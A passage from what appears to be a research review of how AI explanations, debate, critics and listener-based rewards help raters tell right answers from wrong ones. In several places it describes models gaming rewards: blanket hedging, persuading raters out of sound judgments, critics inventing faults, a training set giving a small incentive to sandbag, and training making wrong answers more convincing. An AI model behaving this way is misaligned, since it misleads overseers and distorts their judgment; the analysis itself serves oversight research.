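Larger experiments have also found little overall benefit from explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,626 people who judged the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or answered law-school admission questions. An AI about as accurate as the participants advised them. Some saw only its recommendation and confidence, while others also saw highlighted phrases or a short written argument. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with the recommendation and confidence alone, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation.

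Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it made them less accurate on beer reviews and law-school questions, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suspect that these mistakes were obvious enough to make people wary. The AI systems were classifiers that predate today's chatbots, and human experts wrote the arguments for the law-school questions. So people tend to follow plausible arguments for wrong answers even when a language model didn't write them.

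*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. If it highlights a path, a person can trace it in seconds, much faster than they could solve the maze. If it instead lists the features of the maze that most influenced its answer, the person learns something about the AI but still can't tell whether there is a way out.

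Fok and Weld reviewed 29 decision tasks from published experiments, looking for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, it also happened when people saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were known, so their review supports the theory but doesn't really test it.

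If the highlighted path in the maze runs through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. Finding a flaw in an explanation therefore gives a rater some evidence against the answer but doesn't prove it wrong, and a reward for correct verdicts depends on whether the answer is right.

*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations that readers could check directly. Its 354 raters judged answers that a computer system had picked out of Wikipedia passages. One group saw only the passage with the answer highlighted. Another group also saw which sentence supported the answer and which phrases in the question and that sentence referred to the same thing. Raters caught about 45% of wrong answers without this explanation and 50% with it. Accuracy on right answers stayed close to 90%, although a regression that allowed for differences between raters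 and between questions found a small drop. Researchers wrote these explanations by hand, so a real system's would probably help less. Raters accepted about 71% of the system's answers, even though the researchers had told them it was wrong about half the time. In theory, this kind of over-trust lets a model earn more reward through blanket hedging.

Omissions are especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment missed most of them. Six models that could read both images and text checked the same reasoning and caught between 30% and 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. Omissions were also the most common fault in the models' own reasoning.

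The wording of the prompt made a large difference. A general prompt caught 31% of omissions, and one that described the types of error caught 79%, both with false alarms on 20% of the clean reasoning. A third prompt, which asked specifically about omissions, caught 90% but raised false alarms to 50%. Averaging the accuracy on flawed and clean reasoning gives about 56%, 80% and 70%. The second prompt made the checker more accurate, while the third mostly made it flag more reasoning, whether flawed or not. The faults were planted in reasoning about moral situations, and such a fault doesn't always make the conclusion wrong. Still, a model that leaves out a doubtful step is less likely to be caught than one that states the step incorrectly.

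### Better models, more convincing errors

Zhu and colleagues then asked whether the usual ways of improving a model also improve its explanations. They followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through four stages of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate good answers, and preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of answers to favour the one that a judge preferred. The last stage is the released model. These are the results for Tulu on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

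| | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.324 | 0.659 | 0.822 | 0.882 |
| v_bal | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.839 |
| Right answers, accepted at first (TP) | 0.716 | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| Right answers, rejected at first (FN) | 0.633 | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.897 |
| Wrong answers, rejected at first (TN) | 0.897 | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.830 |
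| Wrong answers, accepted at first (FP) | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.602 | 0.656 |

From the base version to the released one, v_bal rose for both models on all four benchmarks, by between 0.05 and 0.13. Zhu and colleagues are therefore a little too pessimistic about the averages when they conclude that post-training greatly improves accuracy but doesn't consistently improve verifiability. But most of the improvement came from raters getting better at accepting right answers, and the true-negative score fell in all eight comparisons. When raters had rejected a wrong answer without an explanation, they were more likely to accept it after seeing the released model's explanation than after seeing the base model's.

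Preference optimisation is the most likely reason that raters struggle to judge correctness from these explanations. Tulu's false-positive score on GSM8K fell from 0.717 to 0.602 at that stage of training. Across the eight comparisons, the true-negative score fell every time and the false-positive score fell six times. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training polishes every explanation, including those for wrong answers, and so removes cues that raters could have used. Wen and colleagues similarly found that training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing.

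The consistent direction of the changes is better evidence than the size of any one of them. After preference optimisation, Tulu got only about 36 of 200 problems wrong, split between two cells. In different parts of their paper, Zhu and colleagues give the released model's false-positive score on GSM8K as 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424, a wider spread than the drop they attribute to preference optimisation. Another possible cause of these changes is that a model stops making easy mistakes as it improves, so the errors that remain may be harder to spot however the model explains them.

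The same doubt applies to their comparison of seven models of different strengths, in which the more accurate models tended to have lower v_bal. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, OLMo 2 answered 56.3% of questions correctly and had a v_bal of 0.654, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 83.3% correctly and had a v_bal of 0.563. DeepSeek's explanations exposed only 5% of the errors in the false-positive cell, compared with 48% for OLMo's. When raters had correctly rejected one of DeepSeek's wrong answers without an explanation, they accepted it nearly three-quarters of the time when given one. The raters were small models that may well have known less than DeepSeek, which would make its errors hard for them to catch however the explanations were worded.

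The comparison is less reliable on the maths benchmarks, because the most accurate models made only about three to six errors in 200 problems. Llama 4 Maverick was also a clear exception, solving 90.3% of the MATH500 problems and having the highest v_bal of all seven models, 0.833. Strong models can evidently write explanations that let raters catch their errors, at least on some tasks.

Choosing the best of several answers didn't reliably help either. When Zhu and colleagues had a model pick from five answers the one it judged most likely to be correct, Tulu's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 8.8 percentage points, but its v_bal rose by only 0.006. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose by 4 points and v_bal fell by 0.05.

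Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a similar tension with a different measure. They gave a weak model increasingly long opening parts of a stronger model's working and recorded how often it could finish the problem correctly. The working's *transfer utility* is the weak model's average success rate over all lengths. Across 84,396 pieces of working by 12 open models, more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but had the second-lowest transfer utility.

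In maths, working that a weak model could continue was also easier for a weak model to check. Transfer utility correlated with the share of the checker's error reports that were correct, at 0.90 for errors planted by the researchers and 0.87 for natural errors. After controlling for the length of the working, these correlations were 0.84 and 0.48. On graduate-level science questions, no benefit remained after the same correction. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a weak checker can retrace a calculation but can't supply scientific facts it doesn't know. They studied the models' intermediate reasoning rather than explanations written for a reader, and a correlation across 12 models can't show that making working easier to continue would make its errors easier to catch.

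### Hedging the least confident answers

If better models don't automatically write more useful explanations, an obvious remedy is to make each explanation sound as sure as the model really is. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a sweep over the share of answers to hedge:

1. They estimated the model's confidence in each answer in one of three ways: the average log-probability of the words in its response, a score that the model stated between 0 and 1, or the probability it gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.
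2. They ranked the answers by confidence.
3. A model reworded the explanations for the least confident k% so that they sounded unsure, but kept the same information and conclusion.
4. The raters judged the whole set, which gave one value of v_bal. The researchers repeated this for values of k from 0% to 100%.

If low confidence were a good sign of error, v_bal should peak at an intermediate k, where the hedges cover most of the wrong answers and few of the right ones. For three small models on three benchmarks, the best k was usually at one of the extremes, most often 100%, so hedging only the doubtful answers usually worked no better than hedging all or none of them. Even the best k typically raised v_bal by less than 0.02 over no hedging.

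Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that the models often fail to detect their own errors. That is plausible for models of this size, and it fits Damani and colleagues' finding that a similar model's confidence scores were barely better than chance before training. Over-trusting raters would also produce the frequent peak at 100%.

The sweep suggests that these models had no useful way to choose which answers to hedge. It doesn't show that a model trained on a discrimination reward would hedge everything, because nobody trained a model here and a gain of 0.02 is a weak incentive. The true incentive could be larger, though. The doubts in the sweep came from a short instruction to express uncertainty, whereas training would try many kinds of doubt and reinforce the ones that changed raters' judgments most.

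*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* had more success matching the doubt expressed in explanations to the models' confidence. It used older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked people to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations left out useful information about errors that was present in the models' internal confidence.

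The researchers then prepared explanations that began with some version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and showed them to people regardless of how confident the model was. When they afterwards kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Several differences could explain why this worked and the sweep didn't. The researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, which makes confidence a more useful signal than it is on an ordinary test. Their wording also expressed high confidence where the model had it, while Zhu and colleagues only added doubt. Finally, people gave probabilities, which can shift after a small change in wording that wouldn't flip a yes-or-no verdict.

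For a discrimination reward, the gap between 0.60 and 0.75 shows how much a model might gain by learning to report its confidence, without explaining anything better. The reasoning itself seems to have helped these readers little. Across all the explanations in the second experiment, whether or not the tone matched the model's confidence, people's AUC was 0.54 with a long explanation and 0.57 with a bare statement of how sure the model was. A well-matched tone also didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across those experiments, people were right 33% of the time when they overrode the model, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

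Bansal and colleagues got a similar result with a scheme that adapted explanations to the AI's confidence. It explained only the recommended answer when the AI was confident, and also presented the case for the runner-up when it wasn't. People relied less on recommendations the AI was unsure about, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly.

### Adding information from outside the explanation

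Changing the style of an explanation, like changing its tone, doesn't change the information in it. Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations as numbered steps, in formal prose, or more briefly. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered v_bal for every model, by up to 0.08. On MATH500, the effects were small and mixed.

Two other methods did better. *Reflect-and-rephrase* compares the original response with several alternative responses to the same question and notes where they disagree. A model then rewrites the explanation to highlight the doubtful steps while keeping the final answer. In the coat problem, if one attempt gives $50 and another gives $48, at least one must be wrong, and comparing them shows that they differ over the second 20%.

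*Oracle-rephrase* uses a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a fact-checker. The rewriting model splits the explanation into separate claims, and Sonnet marks each one as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewriting model then puts a visible note beside every claim that wasn't marked correct. The table shows how much each method changed v_bal.

| Model | Reflect, GSM8K | Reflect, MATH500 | Reflect, TruthfulQA | Oracle, MMLU | Oracle, TruthfulQA |
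|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.027 | +0.040 | +0.007 | +0.086 | +0.069 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | +0.048 | +0.024 | −0.069 | +0.066 | +0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.083 | +0.061 | −0.027 | +0.045 | +0.026 |

Reflect-and-rephrase helped every model in maths, but not on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Zhu and colleagues reason that comparing several attempts can reveal an inconsistent calculation, whereas a factual claim has to be checked against a known fact. A model that has learned a common myth may repeat it each time.

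Both methods give the rewriter evidence that the original explanation lacked. Asking the same model to recheck its answer is unlikely to be enough. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a fresh conversation and without knowing which model had written the answer. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

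Greater suspicion among raters may explain part of the gain for Llama on MATH500, since reflect-and-rephrase also expresses uncertain steps more tentatively. Llama's scores rose by about 0.11 in both wrong-answer cells but fell by 0.05 and 0.02 in the right-answer cells. Suspicion alone can't explain the gains for OLMo, whose scores rose in all four cells on both maths benchmarks, because it would also make raters reject more right answers.

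Oracle-rephrase is weaker evidence of what a model could learn to do by itself. A note from a much stronger model saying that a claim is false nearly gives the rater the answer, so the gain partly reflects how good the fact-checker is. Reflect-and-rephrase needs only further attempts at the question, which a developer can easily collect during training. Its instructions are also to make possible errors visible instead of persuading the reader, which is much the same behavior that a discrimination reward encourages.

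### From a measurement to a reward

None of the models in these studies was rewarded for exposing its own mistakes. A low score could therefore mean that a model can't detect its errors, or that it can but was never rewarded for revealing them. The hedging sweep suggests that small models can't detect their errors, while the gap between models' confidence and readers' judgement suggests that at least some others can but don't reveal them. Measurement alone can't show how far training could fix the problem.

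It also can't show how a model would behave once its reward depended on the score. For instance, v_bal works well for comparing explanations but would have a serious flaw as a reward. Like balanced accuracy, it favours accepting only answers that are more likely than average to be right, but it calculates that average separately for the answers the rater accepts before seeing an explanation and those the rater rejects. Suppose 95% of the answers a rater accepts without an explanation are right. The model would then earn more reward on average if the rater rejected any of these answers with less than a 95% chance of being right, even one with a 90% chance.

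The reverse happens among answers that the rater rejects at first. If 30% of those are right, the model gains by persuading the rater to accept any answer with more than a 30% chance of being right, even though most answers just above 30% are wrong. A model trained on v_bal could therefore score higher by talking raters out of both sensible acceptances and sensible rejections. Measurements of existing models wouldn't reveal this problem, because none of those models has been trained to raise the score.

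## Whether an opposing critic helps a judge when no model is trained

The rewriting methods that worked best for Zhu and colleagues brought in information from outside the original explanation. A second model that checks the answer and objects to it could supply such information. Several experiments have tested this by prompting existing models to argue in front of a judge, without training them to do so.

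### Debate and consultancy

In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

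Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. A judge who always believes the consultant, or never does, therefore scores 50%. In a debate, one side always has the right answer, so picking a side at random also scores 50%. Plain accuracy in both settings therefore measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones, as balanced accuracy does.

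This arrangement makes consultancy artificially easy to beat, because a model in ordinary use argues for its own answer, which is usually right. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses its own answer, so the judge sees the model's real mistakes about as often as the model makes them.

### When the judge lacks the source

Debate did best in early experiments that hid information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the arguing models could read. Software marked which of the models' quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. The figures for AI judges were 48%, 54% and 76%, when consultants and debaters submitted the most persuasive of 16 drafts. An AI judge that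 could read the story was right 92.5% of the time.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it beat letting the judge answer alone mostly when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge and debaters had the same information, as in questions on maths or science, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate as a judge and Gemini 1.0 Pro didn't gain significantly. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, both did worse with debate than alone.

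Kenton and colleagues also had the model argue for the answer it chose. In open consultancy, judges sided with the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, judges were much better at catching wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Because the model was right on 84% to 88% of the text questions, adding an opponent generally didn't improve overall accuracy and often lowered it. A reward for raw accuracy would therefore not reward the opponent for helping judges catch wrong answers, while one for balanced accuracy might.

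### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) reports the experiment closest to a rater checking an explained answer. One copy of a model, the proposer, answered a problem and argued for its answer. A second copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, then decided whether the answer was right. The baseline was open consultancy, which nearly always used the same answers, so the main difference was that it had no critic.

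The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems, where a right answer had to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from examples and produce an exact grid. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 score for right answers, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), and the F1 score for wrong answers, 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN). A rater who accepts 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones without reading them scores 0.95 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.47. The careful rater who accepted 81 of those right answers and rejected 6 of the wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 0.70. Like balanced accuracy, macro-F1 penalises accepting everything, but it also changes with the share of answers that are right.

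| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points (95% interval) | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
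| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

The falls of 7.3 to 10.0 points in the last column understate the change, because most answers were right. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's answers were wrong, so its judge accepted roughly 61% of the wrong answers after consultancy and 33% after debate. It accepted about 95% of the right answers both times. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.67 without the critic and 0.81 with it. If the critic had only made the judge reject more answers overall, the judge would have accepted fewer right ones too, so the critic must have helped it distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

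In the puzzles, a one-sided explanation reduced the judge's total errors but made wrong answers more convincing. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected right answers in 21.0% of all cases and accepted wrong ones in 16.0%. After the proposer had argued for its answer, Opus 4.5 rejected right answers in 2.5% of all cases and accepted wrong ones in 27.7%. With a critic present, the figures were 0.8% and 18.5%.

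How much the critic adds depends heavily on the judge model and its instructions. The original instructions told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and build their own tests. When Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but barely changed in debate. The gain from debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they consider the lower figure the sounder estimate. When the 122B model itself was the judge, the gain was 3.3 points under the original instructions and 1.9 points, no longer significant, under the simpler ones.

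Extra text doesn't explain the gain from adding a critic. Adding a second consultant that argued for its own answer made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and made the smaller pairing's judge worse. One independent check by the critic was enough, without further rebuttals between the critic and the proposer. On the three pairings that benefited from a critic, judges gave the same verdict with and without those rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time.

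### Why it worked on only three pairings

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps when two conditions hold. Both conditions held on the three successful pairings and failed on the other two.

To help the judge, the critic has to be better than the judge at classifying answers. For gpt-oss, the critic's own agree-or-disagree verdicts had a slightly lower macro-F1 than those of a judge who saw only the answer. For the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic's macro-F1 was only 0.7 points higher. It wasn't enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true of all five pairings.

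The judge also has to check what the critic claims. One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. Without a critic, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing worked through the supplied examples and accepted a faulty program. When a critic argued that the total can never be below 2n − 1, the judge derived this bound itself, tried a tree with three nodes, and found that the program would accept a total of 3 when the minimum is 5.

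The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, dismissed a similar objection. When a critic correctly reported that a program failed on an input of 0, the judge replied that the code had a special case for 0, which it didn't, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Among its correct verdicts, this judge did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges in the successful pairings checked in 78% to 100% of cases. These figures come from transcripts labelled by a Claude Opus model. Nobody has measured how well its labels agree with a human's, but a drop this large is unlikely to be a labelling error.

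Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the results can't show whether either one alone would be enough. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Every judge came from the same company as its debater, and a critic from another company might notice different errors.

The first condition is also less of a discovery than it seems, because a judge who copied the critic would gain exactly when the critic was the better classifier. Copying would have worked about as well on the successful pairings, where the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The judges saw the critic's verdict together with its reasoning, so it isn't clear how much the reasoning added to an "agree" or "disagree" alone.

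### People and models as judges

People can benefit from debate too. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about subjects such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each participant judged only one pair. They chose the statement they believed, read three rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general subject.

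Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who had a consultancy. The two groups started at different levels, and with so few people the gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The changes in individual answers are better evidence. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the true statement, while only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched away from it. In the consultancy group, 16 of the 39 who had been wrong switched to the true statement, and 18 of the 41 who had been right switched away from it. Consultancy changed people's minds about as often in either direction, yet the average confidence of that group rose from 57% to 73%, more than in the debate group.

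The results varied by model, so the title's claim about AI judges is too sweeping. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and it did no better with a consultant. The stronger models had probably already learned many of the facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information.

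Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about the subject, so that some judges would have something to correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 barely changed. But the researchers told each judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise its view if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

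An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), tested judges with real and often strong beliefs. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued in both debate and consultancy, using reference sources. Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

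That flat average hides large effects on individual judgements. When a judge was wrong and the consultant argued for the truth, the judge switched to the correct view in 75% of sessions. When the judge was right and the consultant argued for a falsehood, the judge gave up the correct view in 51%. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views, but by only 4.7 points for sceptics, which was not significant. AI judges in this study, including GPT-4o itself, did better after debate than after consultancy, so Claude Sonnet 4's result doesn't hold for AI judges in general.

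In most of the successful cases, the arguing models could offer something the judge lacked, such as a quotation, a reference or a counterexample. An AI critic could therefore help people who can't check an answer on their own. It seems less likely to help a rater model that already knows as much as the critic, or one that repeats objections without testing them.

### Critics without a reward

None of these experiments trained a debater, consultant or critic on the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only after training has converged. They also note that their models had already been trained to be honest, which may handicap whichever one has to defend a wrong answer. Training a model to win could remove that handicap. Elasky and colleagues likewise measured only how accurately judges label answers, and warn that training a model on better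 labels doesn't guarantee a better model.

Those labels also need a reliable answer key. In an earlier run on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, which marked code as wrong when the debaters had good reason to defend it. A discrimination reward based on that key would have penalised explanations for leading judges to the correct verdict.

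Untrained critics already make the kind of mistake that a reward could reinforce. On code, they objected to right answers in 3.0% to 10.7% of all their decisions, often after tracing the program incorrectly. One critic left out a step that updated a variable, concluded that a correct program failed, and repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. Lyu and colleagues' work on loopholes suggests that training can amplify such behaviour because the model already produces it. Rewarding a critic for every rejection would encourage it to invent faults in any answer. Rewarding it for correct verdicts would discourage invented faults that made the judge reject a right answer, but if the answer was wrong, an invented fault would earn as much reward as the real one.

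## Training a model on whether the rater reached the right verdict

Only two experiments come close to training a model on whether its explanation led a rater to the correct verdict. In 2024, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to answer trivia questions in a way that made a listener accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind rewarded a critic for leading a fixed judge to the correct verdict on another model's maths solutions. Other experiments have used similar rewards with a different target, such as a person's rating or the model's own behaviour.

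### Teaching a model when to sound sure

The 2024 method, LACIE, uses a speaker that answers questions and a listener that decides whether to accept the answers. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had Mistral 7B, a small open model, answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each, in a sentence or two that conveyed how confident it was. The same model then acted as the listener and gave the probability that it would accept each response. The researchers told it to pretend to know nothing about the world and to judge only the phrasing. They also replaced the answer with a placeholder, because the listener otherwise accepted most of what the same model had written. A response counted as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above 0.66, the median for the training data.

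They then trained the speaker with direct preference optimisation, which takes two responses to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. LACIE's ranking of outcomes allows five kinds of pair, and the training set had 2,757 of each.

| Preferred response | Other response | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Sound sure |
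| Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Sound unsure |
| Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Be right |
| Wrong, rejected | Right, rejected | Be wrong |
| Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Be right and sound unsure |

The training data favour caution, because twice as many pairs train the speaker to sound unsure as to sound sure. Oddly, the fourth row favours an unsure wrong answer over an unsure right answer to the same question. This gives the speaker a small incentive to sandbag, although twice as many pairs train it to be right.

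The best evidence that LACIE works comes from a test with five people. They judged Mistral 7B's answers to 100 questions from before and after training, and the researchers dropped any question whose answer the person already knew. These are the results implied by the published counts:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
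| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.54 | 0.70 |

A model trained on a simulated listener helped real people judge its answers. They accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, a statistically significant drop, and rejected only one more right answer. The test was small, though, and some of the extra rejections may have been of responses such as "I don't know", which contain no answer to accept.

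### Was the extra doubt selective?

This training raised the listener's AUC from 0.54 to 0.74 for Mistral 7B, from 0.57 to 0.72 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.53 to 0.80 for Llama 3 70B. Training on correctness alone raised it only to between 0.58 and 0.65. The AUC would have stayed the same if the speaker had learned to doubt everything equally. The researchers also labelled 100 responses by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and found that the trained model hedged and abstained more on questions it got wrong and gave more detail when it was right.

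The rise in abstention was less precise. All three models began declining to answer many more questions, even though none of the training examples contained an abstention. The figures below are per 100 questions, before and after training.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 55 → 45 | 44 → 30 | 1 → 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49 → 39 | 38 → 26 | 13 → 35 |
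| Llama 3 70B | 58 → 46 | 29 → 21 | 13 → 33 |

The models tended to decline questions they were likely to get wrong. Before training, Mistral 7B was right on 33% of the questions it later declined and 62% of the rest. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 47% and 64%, and it lost about 12 right answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. All the training pairs came from Mistral 7B's responses, so Llama may have learned to decline questions that are hard only for a smaller model.

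Accuracy rose slightly for all three models on the questions they still answered. This is some evidence that they didn't learn to give worse answers on purpose, despite the odd pairs in the training data.

LACIE training can help the listener tell right answers from wrong ones without making the model decline many questions. The chat version of Llama 3 70B, which had already learned to follow instructions, declined only 4.6% of questions after training, up from 2.3%. Its accuracy fell by one point, to 73%, while the listener's AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.70. But the listener also accepted fewer of the right answers, 87% instead of 98%.

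The learned caution also carried over to TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. Mistral 7B's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, compared with 0.39 after training on correctness alone. Its informativeness score, which is generally zero for "I don't know", fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

LACIE is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to flag its doubtful answers, but much weaker evidence on whether a model can learn to explain them, because the listener couldn't check anything. When asked which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model answered December, stated 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." To a listener that judges only phrasing, this is as good as a real reason. In the coat problem, the explanation that reveals the slip would get no extra reward unless it also sounded less sure. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues noticed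 that the trained model often stressed how easy a question was, which they thought might annoy users.

### Other experiments with listeners

Later researchers have borrowed from LACIE without repeating its central test. *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains models to state their confidence, describes LACIE's aim as making correct responses confident and incorrect ones unconfident. This omits the listener, which matters little when the listener responds only to tone.

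Two researchers who worked on LACIE later helped develop a reward that uses listeners but doesn't check whether the answer is correct. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut off a speaker's reasoning a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. Three other models continued from each point, and the speaker earned a point whenever one of them reached the speaker's own answer, right or wrong. With this reward alone, two models became about 4 percentage points more likely to admit that a hint had changed their answer, but their average accuracy fell by 3.2 and 2.2 points.

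Adding a bonus for right answers, worth up to a quarter of the total reward, didn't help. Both models ended up slightly less accurate and slightly less likely to admit to hints than before training. Sivakumaran and colleagues had more success teaching correctness in a separate step, which raised accuracy and kept much of the gain in openness. A larger bonus might have worked, but this result suggests that combining the two goals in one reward is harder than the theory implies.

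Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, tied the listener's reward to the correct answer. Their model reasoned about which of two AI-generated images people had preferred. A fixed listener model read the reasoning without the final choice and gave its own probability for the image people had picked. The reasoning model earned 0.5 for a correct choice and up to 0.25 more for the listener's confidence in the correct image.

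Adding the listener barely changed accuracy on a standard test, from 67.2% to 67.4%, but raised it from 72% to 76% on images from newer generators. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a fixed sentence, accuracy fell to 70% for the model trained with a listener but didn't fall for the one trained without. Training with the listener had apparently made the model's choice depend more on its reasoning. But this method rewards reasoning that points to the right image, so it gives the model no incentive to expose an error in a choice it has already made.

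Shortly before LACIE, Band and colleagues published their reward, which depends on a reader's forecast. They were more alert to one form of gaming. A model could look perfectly calibrated by attaching the same confidence to every claim, if that confidence matched its average accuracy, but readers would learn nothing about any particular claim. They therefore plotted readers' confidence against accuracy, and found that confidence covered a wide range and stayed close to accuracy throughout. Results were similar for human and simulated readers.

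They trained the model with a small model in place of the reader, and penalized it for drifting too far from its starting point to discourage tricks that worked only on the small model. On trivia, the trained model was about as accurate as one rewarded for factual correctness, and its readers were much better calibrated. As in LACIE, they told readers in the evaluation to set aside what they already knew, so it measured how well readers picked up the confidence in the text, not how well they could check it.

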